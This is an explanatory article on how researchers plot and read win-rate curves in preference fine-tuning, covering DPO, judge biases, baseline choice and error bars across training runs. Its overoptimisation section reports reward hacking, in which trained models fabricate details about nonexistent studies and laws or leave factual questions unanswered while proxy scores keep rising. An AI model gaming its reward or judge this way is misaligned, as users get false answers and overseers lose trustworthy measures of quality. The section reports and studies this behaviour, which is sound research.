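# Win-rate curves in preference fine-tuning: measuring sample efficiency and comparing methods by training step

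## How preference fine-tuning works and how its progress is plotted

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use it late in building a chat assistant, when the model can already follow instructions, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Researchers who propose a new method usually try to show that it learns faster than existing ones, often with a win-rate curve. At intervals during training, they compare the model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, record how often the model wins, and plot that share against some measure of training. They often call the method whose curve rises first more sample-efficient, meaning that it needs fewer judgements to reach the same quality. Whether the curve supports that claim depends on how they produced each point and what they put on the horizontal axis.

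### From preference pairs to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. All later training is called post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it by method. Supervised fine-tuning uses example responses to teach the model the format of questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning works mostly on style and on qualities that people recognise but find hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

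Preference fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Most methods also keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model, to measure how far training has moved the model. In the classic recipe, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt $x$, and a labeller, either a person or another model, picks the better one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labeller's judgement on one pair is called a preference label, and it is the "sample" in sample efficiency.

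To learn from these labels, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. This is a strong assumption, and real judgements need not satisfy it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the model implies that A beats C with probability about 0.778.

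The older route from labels to a better model has two stages. Researchers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. They adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the language model so as to raise the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this second stage as

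$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Without the penalty the model can drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

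Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from a known result: for any reward function, the model that best meets the goal is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. That leaves a loss that depends on nothing but the two models' probabilities for the two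 responses. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response $y$ to the reference model's. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big).$$

Before the first update, the two models are identical, both ratios equal one, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*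 that the loss uses only the direction of a preference, not its strength, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

The original version of DPO is offline, meaning it learns from pairs collected before training begins. But DPO does not depend on how the responses were produced, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, so the same loss also works for online methods, which collect labels on the model's own responses during training. In the simplest online version, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies, the current model writes the responses for each new batch, a labeller compares them, and the ordinary DPO loss updates the model before the next batch. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) ran this version of online DPO as a comparison method, which had used 12,800 labels after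 100 rounds.

The reward-model approach does not fit either description neatly. During reinforcement learning the model writes new responses, but in the standard recipe the reward model scores them and the labeller adds no new preference labels.

### The vocabulary of a training run

All of these methods change the model's parameters in small updates called training steps, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists as "iterations". The set of examples used for one step is a batch; for DPO, each example is a preference pair. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. The learning rate controls how strongly each step changes the parameters.

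A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A run is one complete training from one random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning to two small models, then trained them with DPO for five epochs on 5,000 preference pairs and kept a checkpoint from each epoch. Training used every label five times, so the number of steps does not measure the number of labels.

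### How researchers make a win-rate curve

Before training, researchers choose a judge, a fixed baseline and a set of test prompts that the model will not train on. The baseline may be the starting model, another trained model or a set of human-written answers. Rafailov and colleagues used human-written reference summaries as the baseline for summarisation and the responses that people had preferred in the test data as the baseline for dialogue. Their judge was GPT-4. Other researchers use human judges or a reward model that scores each response separately.

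During training they save a checkpoint every $k$ steps. Each checkpoint then writes a response to every test prompt, and the judge compares it with the baseline's response to the same prompt. With $n$ prompts, the win rate is

$$W = \frac{n_{\mathrm{win}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\mathrm{tie}}}{n}.$$

Khorasani and colleagues use this formula. Their judge is a reward model, and they count a tie when its scores for the two responses differ by no more than one millionth. On a given set of prompts, they compare every method against the same saved baseline responses, so no method is judged against weaker responses than another.

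A language model that reads both responses together needs more care, because its verdict can depend on which response it sees first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which is within the range of chance. Such totals can hide a lot of inconsistency on individual questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three fairly small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order should reverse the verdict, but it did not for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with a Qwen model and 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct.

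To correct for position bias, evaluators run the judge twice on each pair of responses, once in each order. A response that wins both times scores a win, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as a tie, worth half a win. If a checkpoint wins both comparisons on 90 of 200 prompts, splits them on 50 and loses both on 60, its win rate is $(90 + 25)/200$, or 57.5%. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes a tool that computes win rates during training, by default against the initial model or the reference model. The tool shuffles the order of the two responses and runs the judge only once. Shuffling keeps position bias from favouring one side on average, but the order still affects each verdict.

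The number $W$ is an estimate. Zhang and Ranganath define the quantity behind it as an average over three things: the prompts, the responses that the model might write, and the responses that the baseline might write. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\; P(y \succ y_0 \mid x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. A test on a few hundred prompts, with one response to each, approximates this average with some noise. The definition also makes clear that the win rate belongs to the model together with its generation settings. Rafailov and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. On summarisation, DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature zero and PPO about 57%, but at high temperatures PPO's performance could fall to that of the underlying model without fine-tuning. A curve is only consistent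 with itself if every checkpoint generates text under the same settings.

The win-rate curve plots $W$ for successive checkpoints. When the baseline is the starting model, the curve starts at about 50% because the model is first compared with itself. With other baselines, it can start at any value.

### Two ways to read two curves

When a plot shows win-rate curves for two methods, a reader can draw a vertical line at some amount of training to see which method is ahead there, or a horizontal line at some win rate to see how much training each method needed to reach it. The distinction comes from research on numerical optimisation, where Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, call the vertical reading "fixed-budget" and the horizontal reading "fixed-target".

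Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal reading because only it supports a statement such as "A is seven times faster than B". A vertical gap can't be interpreted this way, because nobody knows in advance how much harder the better score is to reach. With win rates, for example, going from 52% to 54% may take a few hundred labels, while going from 72% to 74% may take many thousands. The vertical reading is still useful in practice. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) points out that every real computation has a limited budget, so a comparison at a fixed budget always has an answer, whereas some runs never reach a fixed target.

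Sample efficiency is a horizontal notion. Let $n_A(w)$ be the number of preference labels that method A has used when its win rate first reaches $w$, and define $n_B(w)$ in the same way. The relative sample efficiency of the two methods at $w$ is the ratio

$$\frac{n_A(w)}{n_B(w)}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that A needed half as many labels as B. The ratio's precision depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If researchers test the model once every 1,000 labels, they know each crossing point only to within 1,000 labels. Win rates are also noisy, so a checkpoint that scores high by chance can make a method seem to cross earlier than it did.

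The ratio need not be the same at every win rate. In the following invented example, both methods train on up to 20,000 labels.

| Win rate $w$ | Labels for A | Labels for B | Ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1.0 |
| 65% | 15,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 70% | not reached by 20,000 | 18,000 | more than 1.1 |

Method A needs half as many labels as method B to reach a 55% win rate, but 1.5 times as many to reach 65%. Someone who chose the target after seeing the curves could make either method look more efficient. A claim of sample efficiency therefore needs to state the win rate used for the comparison, and it is more convincing when the researchers chose that win rate beforehand or report the ratio of labels needed at several win rates.

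Singhal and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the cumulative number of labels and plot win rate against that number. They mostly describe their curves by comparing win rates at equal label counts, which is a vertical reading. When one curve lies above the other throughout, this is enough to rank the methods, because the upper curve reaches any given win rate with no more labels than the lower one. It doesn't show how many labels the better method saves. Suppose that after 10,000 labels method A has a win rate of 62% and method B has just reached 60%. The vertical gap is two points whether A passed 60% at 9,000 labels, saving a tenth, or at 5,000 before levelling off, saving half.

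The ratio also depends on which labels are counted. Singhal and colleagues' method sends some pairs to an outside labeller, which is a fixed reward model in their experiments, and labels the rest with its own learned reward models. They count only the outside labels, which is reasonable if those are the expensive ones.

The last row of the table shows what happens when a method misses the target. Hansen and colleagues suggest running the method for longer, or using the final scores only to rank the methods. They also describe simulated restarts, which add the length of failed runs to that of a successful one, but this requires at least one successful run. If A never reached 70% in any run, we know only that it needs more than 20,000 labels, while B needed 18,000.

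## What a win rate against a fixed baseline measures

Instead of win rate, researchers could track preference fine-tuning by average reward, training loss, or the share of held-out preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. Zhang and Ranganath argue that only a form of win rate respects the data from which the model learns. Their argument supports plotting win rate, but it doesn't settle which opponent or judge to use, and either choice can change which method appears to be ahead.

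### The case for win rate

The proof requires two conditions. One, which Zhang and Ranganath call preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt $x$, a model that always writes the same response $y$, and a baseline that always writes $y_0$. The model's score must then be a strictly increasing function $h$ of the probability that $y$ beats $y_0$. A measure that lacks this property could give a high score to a model that always writes the worse response.

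The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires a mixture's score to be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same rule must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines.

Any model is a mixture of fixed responses, weighted by how often it writes each one. The mixture rule therefore turns every score into an average over simplest cases, and the first condition fixes the score in each of those. The only measures that remain have the form

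$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\; h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big).$$

When $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. When $h(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, it is the model's average reward minus the baseline's.

Accuracy on stored preference pairs doesn't reliably measure the quality of the trained model's responses, because the model might almost never write the responses in those pairs. The DPO loss has a similar problem. Training can improve the ranking of the stored pairs while shifting probability towards bad responses that appear in none of them, so the loss and the win rate can fall together.

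The mixture rule is a substantial assumption. It means a model that is superb on half the prompts and dangerous on the other half can score the same as one that is mediocre on all of them, which a developer who cares about the worst cases may reasonably reject. The theorem is also only about preferences, so if the judge prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer counts as a win.

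Researchers still have to choose the prompts, the baseline, the source of the preferences and the function $h$. Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, one ideal model maximises every version of the win rate against every baseline. But the checkpoints on a curve are not ideal models, and the ranking of two imperfect models can reverse when the baseline or $h$ changes.

### Equal distances on the axis are unequal improvements

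Suppose the trained model's reward exceeds the baseline's by the same gap $d$ on every prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \log\frac{W}{1-W}.$$

| Win rate | Reward gap $d$ | Increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.65 |

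Raising the win rate from 90% to 95% takes nearly twice the improvement in reward that raising it from 50% to 60% does, even though the increase is half as large. A curve therefore flattens near the top even if the model improves at a constant pace. If the reward gap between the model and the baseline grows by 0.5 with every 1,000 labels, the win rate goes from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82%, 88%, 92% and 95%, so the first thousand labels add 12 points and the sixth thousand add 3.

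This distorts comparisons of win rates at a given number of labels, but not the ratio of labels that methods need to reach a given win rate, because stretching the vertical axis does not change the number of labels at which a curve crosses 80%. The distortion does make that number harder to estimate for high win rates. In the same example, a one-point error in the win rate shifts the estimate by about 80 labels near 50% and by about 420 near 95%.

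Real gaps vary from prompt to prompt, so the win rate is an average of many logistic values. A gap of 2 on every prompt gives a win rate of 88%. A gap of 4 on half the prompts and zero on the rest has the same average but gives only 74%. Raising the large gaps from 4 to 6 would add less than one percentage point, while raising the zero gaps to 2 would add 19. The win rate therefore rises more from broad improvement than from further gains on prompts that the model already wins. The formula for $d$ can also give the wrong average gap. It converts 74% into a gap of about 1.05, roughly half the true average.

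Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in DPO training. When they trained on the pairs whose gradients best matched those of a validation set, the average reward margin on test pairs kept growing while the test loss began to rise. They concluded that the margins on a few pairs were growing very large while those on many others were shrinking.

People also differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models this by multiplying the reward difference by a sensitivity $\beta$ that varies between comparisons. The chance of preferring the better response is then the average of $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$ over the distribution of $\beta$. This chance levels off early for comparisons with high sensitivity and rises more slowly for those with low sensitivity, which gives the curve a longer, flatter upper part. Ties can also lower the maximum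 win rate. If the two models' answers to 30% of the prompts are equally good regardless of training, the win rate can't exceed 85%.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, half the prompts ask for letters and half ask for code. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The starting model has a reward of 0 on both kinds of prompt, and a strong outside model has a reward of 3 on both.

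| Method | Reward on letters | Reward on code | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 68% | 38% |

Method B wins 98% of the letter prompts against the starting model, so most of its lead over A on letters adds little to its win rate. Its slight weakness on code lowers its win rate a lot, and A ends up with the higher overall win rate. Against the strong model, A loses on almost all prompts, but B still wins 73% of the letter prompts. When the two methods are compared directly, B wins 57% of the time.

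Judges can add inconsistencies of their own, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval, a widely used set of 805 instructions. In the groups of three models they examined closely, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were close in quality, as competing fine-tuning methods usually are. The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, but the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, yet won 72% against Claude 3 Opus while GPT-4o won 68%. Variation between prompts can produce such a mismatch without any cycles. Whatever the cause, only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 took a turn as the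 baseline.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which opponents give the best model rankings, using 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Very strong and very weak opponents gave the worst rankings. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of the losers was better. The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Replacing the worst opponent with the best raised the rank correlation with human votes by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every model played every other, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of five judges.

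The starting model is the obvious opponent for a win-rate curve. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses it because all the methods being compared start from it, and Imai and colleagues use it to isolate the effect of preference training. However, a successful method soon beats the starting model so often that further improvement barely changes the win rate. Readers also cannot compare win rates from two papers that began with different models.

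The preferred answers in a preference dataset are a convenient alternative, but each was chosen over only one other answer, so their quality is uneven. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses this by reporting win rates for the dataset's preferred and rejected answers alongside the trained model's. The trained model's win rate came close to that of the preferred answers on one dataset and exceeded it on another. The extra win rates provide reference points on the vertical axis. A win rate against answers written by people is easier to interpret, but those answers may differ from a model's in length and layout, and the judge's preferences on both then affect every comparison.

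Using a strong outside model as the baseline makes results comparable across papers. AlpacaEval 2 uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the original Arena-Hard uses a March 2023 version of GPT-4. A small model may begin far below 50% against such opponents, and win rates are as insensitive to improvement near 0% as they are near 100%. When a new method competes with one similar existing method, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a more direct test that uses the new method's model as the opponent. This shows which of the two is better at one checkpoint, but it doesn't replace a curve, which needs the same opponent throughout.

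### What the judge adds

The judge's biases affect every point on the curve. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie stops position bias from favouring either model, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges assessing overall quality chose whichever response came first in both orders on 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second on 5.4%. If position alone decides 22% of comparisons and a checkpoint wins 80% of the rest, its measured win rate is about 73%.

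Length bias is harder to remove because preference training often makes responses longer. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 points stronger than human annotators', while two smaller judges favoured length slightly less than the annotators did. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. A method can therefore raise its win-rate curve by teaching the model to write longer responses, even if they are no better.

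Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed a statistical correction. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\Delta + c_x,$$

where $a$ describes the model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $c_x$ adjusts for the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. If $a$ is 0.4, the length term adds 0.5 and the instruction term is zero, the raw win rate is 71% and the length-controlled one is 60%.

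Correcting for length can change the conclusion. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most methods raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but many lowered the length-controlled one. The best method scored about 36% before the correction and 17% after. Xu and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of responses, from 81.4% to 95.0%. Their comparison somewhat favors length control, because the Arena ranking they used was also adjusted for style.

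Length control is still common. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does the same using the correction built into Arena-Hard v2. Reporting both is sensible because neither is the true win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes much of the effect of length to the amount of information in a response, some of which may be useful to the reader. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that the correction adjusts a model's overall score and does not show whether length still affects the choice between responses to a single prompt.

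Judges also disagree with one another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that a Gemini judge and two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although truncation of some long answers affected those figures. Of 15 rankings that Ayyagari expected from public leaderboards and similar evidence, 12 held up every time the main judge repeated the test, but only 8 held up under every judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, when judging, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, even after correcting for length.

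### When the judge is also the labeller

If the same model supplies the training labels and judges the results, a rising curve shows that the trained model is learning to produce responses that the judge picks. It can't show that the win rate would rise as much with human judges or a different judge model. This setup suits experiments that measure how well a method learns a given set of preferences, which is why Zhang and Ranganath used one model for both purposes in theirs.

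In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own data. They trained one copy of a small model with GPT-4o's help and another with Gemini 1.5's, then had both teachers judge the copies against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. The score was 23.6% when the teachers wrote the training responses and 5.2% when they only picked the better of two responses for DPO. For a copy with an average win rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% under its own teacher and 47.4% under the other judge.

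A difference of five points is modest, but many gaps between competing methods are no larger. Li and colleagues also used a single fixed set of labels, whereas an online method repeatedly queries the labeller on the model's latest responses, which gives training more chances to exploit the labeller's quirks.

### Overoptimisation

When a model is trained far enough against an imperfect reward model or labeller, its training score keeps rising after the quality of its responses has stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimisation. In the founding study, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models against one reward model and scored them with a held-out one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the study's main figure, in which the gap between the two scores shows how far the model has exploited the reward model it was trained against.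 According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that this gap grows predictably with the amount of optimisation.

Later experiments follow the same design, often with the training score labeled the proxy and the held-out score labeled the gold score. Sometimes the gold score falls while the proxy keeps rising. During ordinary PPO training in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the gold score rose slowly and then declined as the proxy climbed. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained with checklists for medical answers peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical test near step 240 and then declined, while its training score rose to 72%.

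In other experiments, the gold score levels off. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models for 600 steps and found that between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run, the gold score stopped rising at step 370. Wang and colleagues say the KL penalty kept it from falling, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score dropped slightly. Their gold score comes from two larger reward models rather than people, though separate language-model judges agreed with it on about 86% of test pairs.

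The models learned different behaviors depending on the reward model. Models trained against a reward model built on Qwen invented details about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things in at least 97% of test questions. Models trained against one built on Llama invented far less, but left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model being trained. Both reward models had the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

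A win-rate curve may flatten because of saturation, because of overoptimisation or because the model has stopped learning. Researchers can often distinguish these causes by rescoring the saved responses against a stronger opponent with an independent judge. If the cause is saturation, the new curve should still rise. If the new curve is flat or falling while the training reward continues to climb, overoptimisation is likelier. If the training reward has levelled off too, the model has probably stopped learning.

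## What error bars across evaluation batches and training runs show

Each point on a win-rate curve is an estimate that would change if researchers repeated the experiment. The size of the change depends on whether they score the same model on new prompts, have it write new responses, run the judge again, or train another model from the same starting point. Many published error bars cover only variation in the evaluation, but a claim that one method learns faster than another is about what would happen in new training runs.

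### Four sources of noise

The test prompts are a sample of the prompts researchers care about, and another sample might be easier or harder for the model. Models generate text partly at random, so a second response to a prompt may lose where the first one won. A language-model judge may also give a different verdict on the same pair if it is run again. Training results vary too, depending on the random seed and which labels researchers happened to collect.

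*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between prompts "data noise" and the variation between responses to one prompt "prediction noise." Researchers can isolate a source of noise by repeating one stage of the experiment. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a test of image generators, regenerated every image with two new seeds. The standard deviation of a model's average win rate was at most 0.9 points for variants of one base model and 1.2 points for variants of another. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the judge's evaluation three times and, separately, repeated supervised fine-tuning with three seeds.

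Suppose researchers train $R$ models with the same method and test each on the same $N$ prompts. Run $r$ scores 1, ½ or 0 on prompt $i$, and this score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the run, an effect of the prompt, and a remainder. If these effects are independent, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar W) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{rest}}^2}{RN}.$$

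The run term shrinks only when researchers train more models. Adding prompts is the only way to shrink the prompt term, which includes chance variation in the baseline's saved responses because every run is compared against the same ones. The remaining term, which shrinks with more models or more prompts, covers randomness in the sampled responses, the judge's inconsistency, and the tendency of some runs to do unusually well on particular prompts.

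Suppose that a model has a 60% win rate and that the variance of a single verdict is 0.24, with 0.08 coming from the prompts and 0.16 from other sources. Suppose also that the true win rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Runs | Prompts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10,240 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2.1 points |
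| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 points |

Evaluating on ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while adding two training runs cuts it by more than a third. This is because an unlucky training run lowers the model's chances of winning on many prompts at once. Wang points out that randomness in sampling responses affects each question separately, whereas a training seed affects them all.

Sometimes evaluation adds more noise than training does. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), which compares training recipes by problem-solving scores, the standard deviation of a single run's score was 0.0142 with four sampled answers per problem. With unlimited answers, it would fall to an estimated 0.0053. Most of the noise therefore came from evaluation, which is easy to repeat, but more evaluation could not remove the rest.

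### Bars across evaluation batches

Suppose one checkpoint wins 60% of its comparisons on 1,024 prompts, with no ties. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for scores of 0 and 1 as

$$\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1{,}024}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 57% to 63%.

If the same prompts are divided into eight evaluation batches of 128, the batch scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, because each batch is small. The standard error of their mean is $4.3/\sqrt{8}$, which is again 1.5 points. The standard deviation describes how much single batches vary, and the standard error describes how precisely the eight together estimate the win rate. Error bars showing the standard deviation would be nearly three times as long as bars showing the standard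 error. Dividing the same prompts into larger batches would shorten the standard deviation bars without improving the estimate, so a caption needs to give the type of bar and the batch size.

Ties make the formula slightly overestimate the standard error, because a score of ½ is closer to the average than a 0 or a 1. If the model wins 50% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 30%, its win rate is still 60%, but the standard error calculated from the actual scores is 1.4 points.

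Counting related verdicts as independent is a more serious error. When a judge reads each pair in both orders, 1,024 prompts produce 2,048 verdicts but not twice the information. Averaging the two verdicts for each prompt, then calculating the standard error across prompts, avoids this error. Miller's clustered standard error handles more complicated groups, such as several questions about one passage. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

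Error bars can be wide when an evaluation uses few prompts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compared its method with PPO on 32 prompts per dataset, with GPT-4o mini judging each pair of responses in both orders. For a win rate near 60%, 32 independent prompts give a standard error of 8.7 points. Treating the 64 verdicts as independent would reduce it to 6.1, which is too low if the judge usually picks the same response in both orders. The paper plots 80% intervals, about a third narrower than 95% intervals. Its method beat PPO on both datasets at every KL penalty strength tested. Each strength required new training, so this consistency is some evidence that the advantage holds across runs, but every comparison within a dataset used the same 32 prompts.

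Evaluators can reduce response noise by sampling several responses to each prompt. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the questions still vary in difficulty. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, the model might always get a question right that it previously answered correctly 60% of the time.

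None of these techniques shows how a second training run would turn out. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) states that its error bars for win rates against GPT-4 treat each prompt as an independent sample. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) presents similar standard errors, calculated by AlpacaEval's software, as reflecting the "stability" of each training method. For a Llama model trained with DPO, it reports a raw win rate of 16.8% with a standard error of 1.3 points. Miller's formula gives the same standard error using only the win rate and the number of AlpacaEval prompts (805), so the standard error cannot show how stable DPO training is.

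The word "seed" can cause the same confusion. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports results for three random seeds, but it used them only to repeat the evaluation of the same trained models because, according to the paper, repeating the training was too expensive. Scores on one image-generation test ranged only from 0.925 to 0.929, which shows that the evaluation was repeatable but not whether another training run would have done as well.

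### How much training runs differ

An effect can be highly significant within one training run and disappear in the next. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with two different objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. For one objective, the three runs gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant against its own run's controls, but the signs differed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two objectives.

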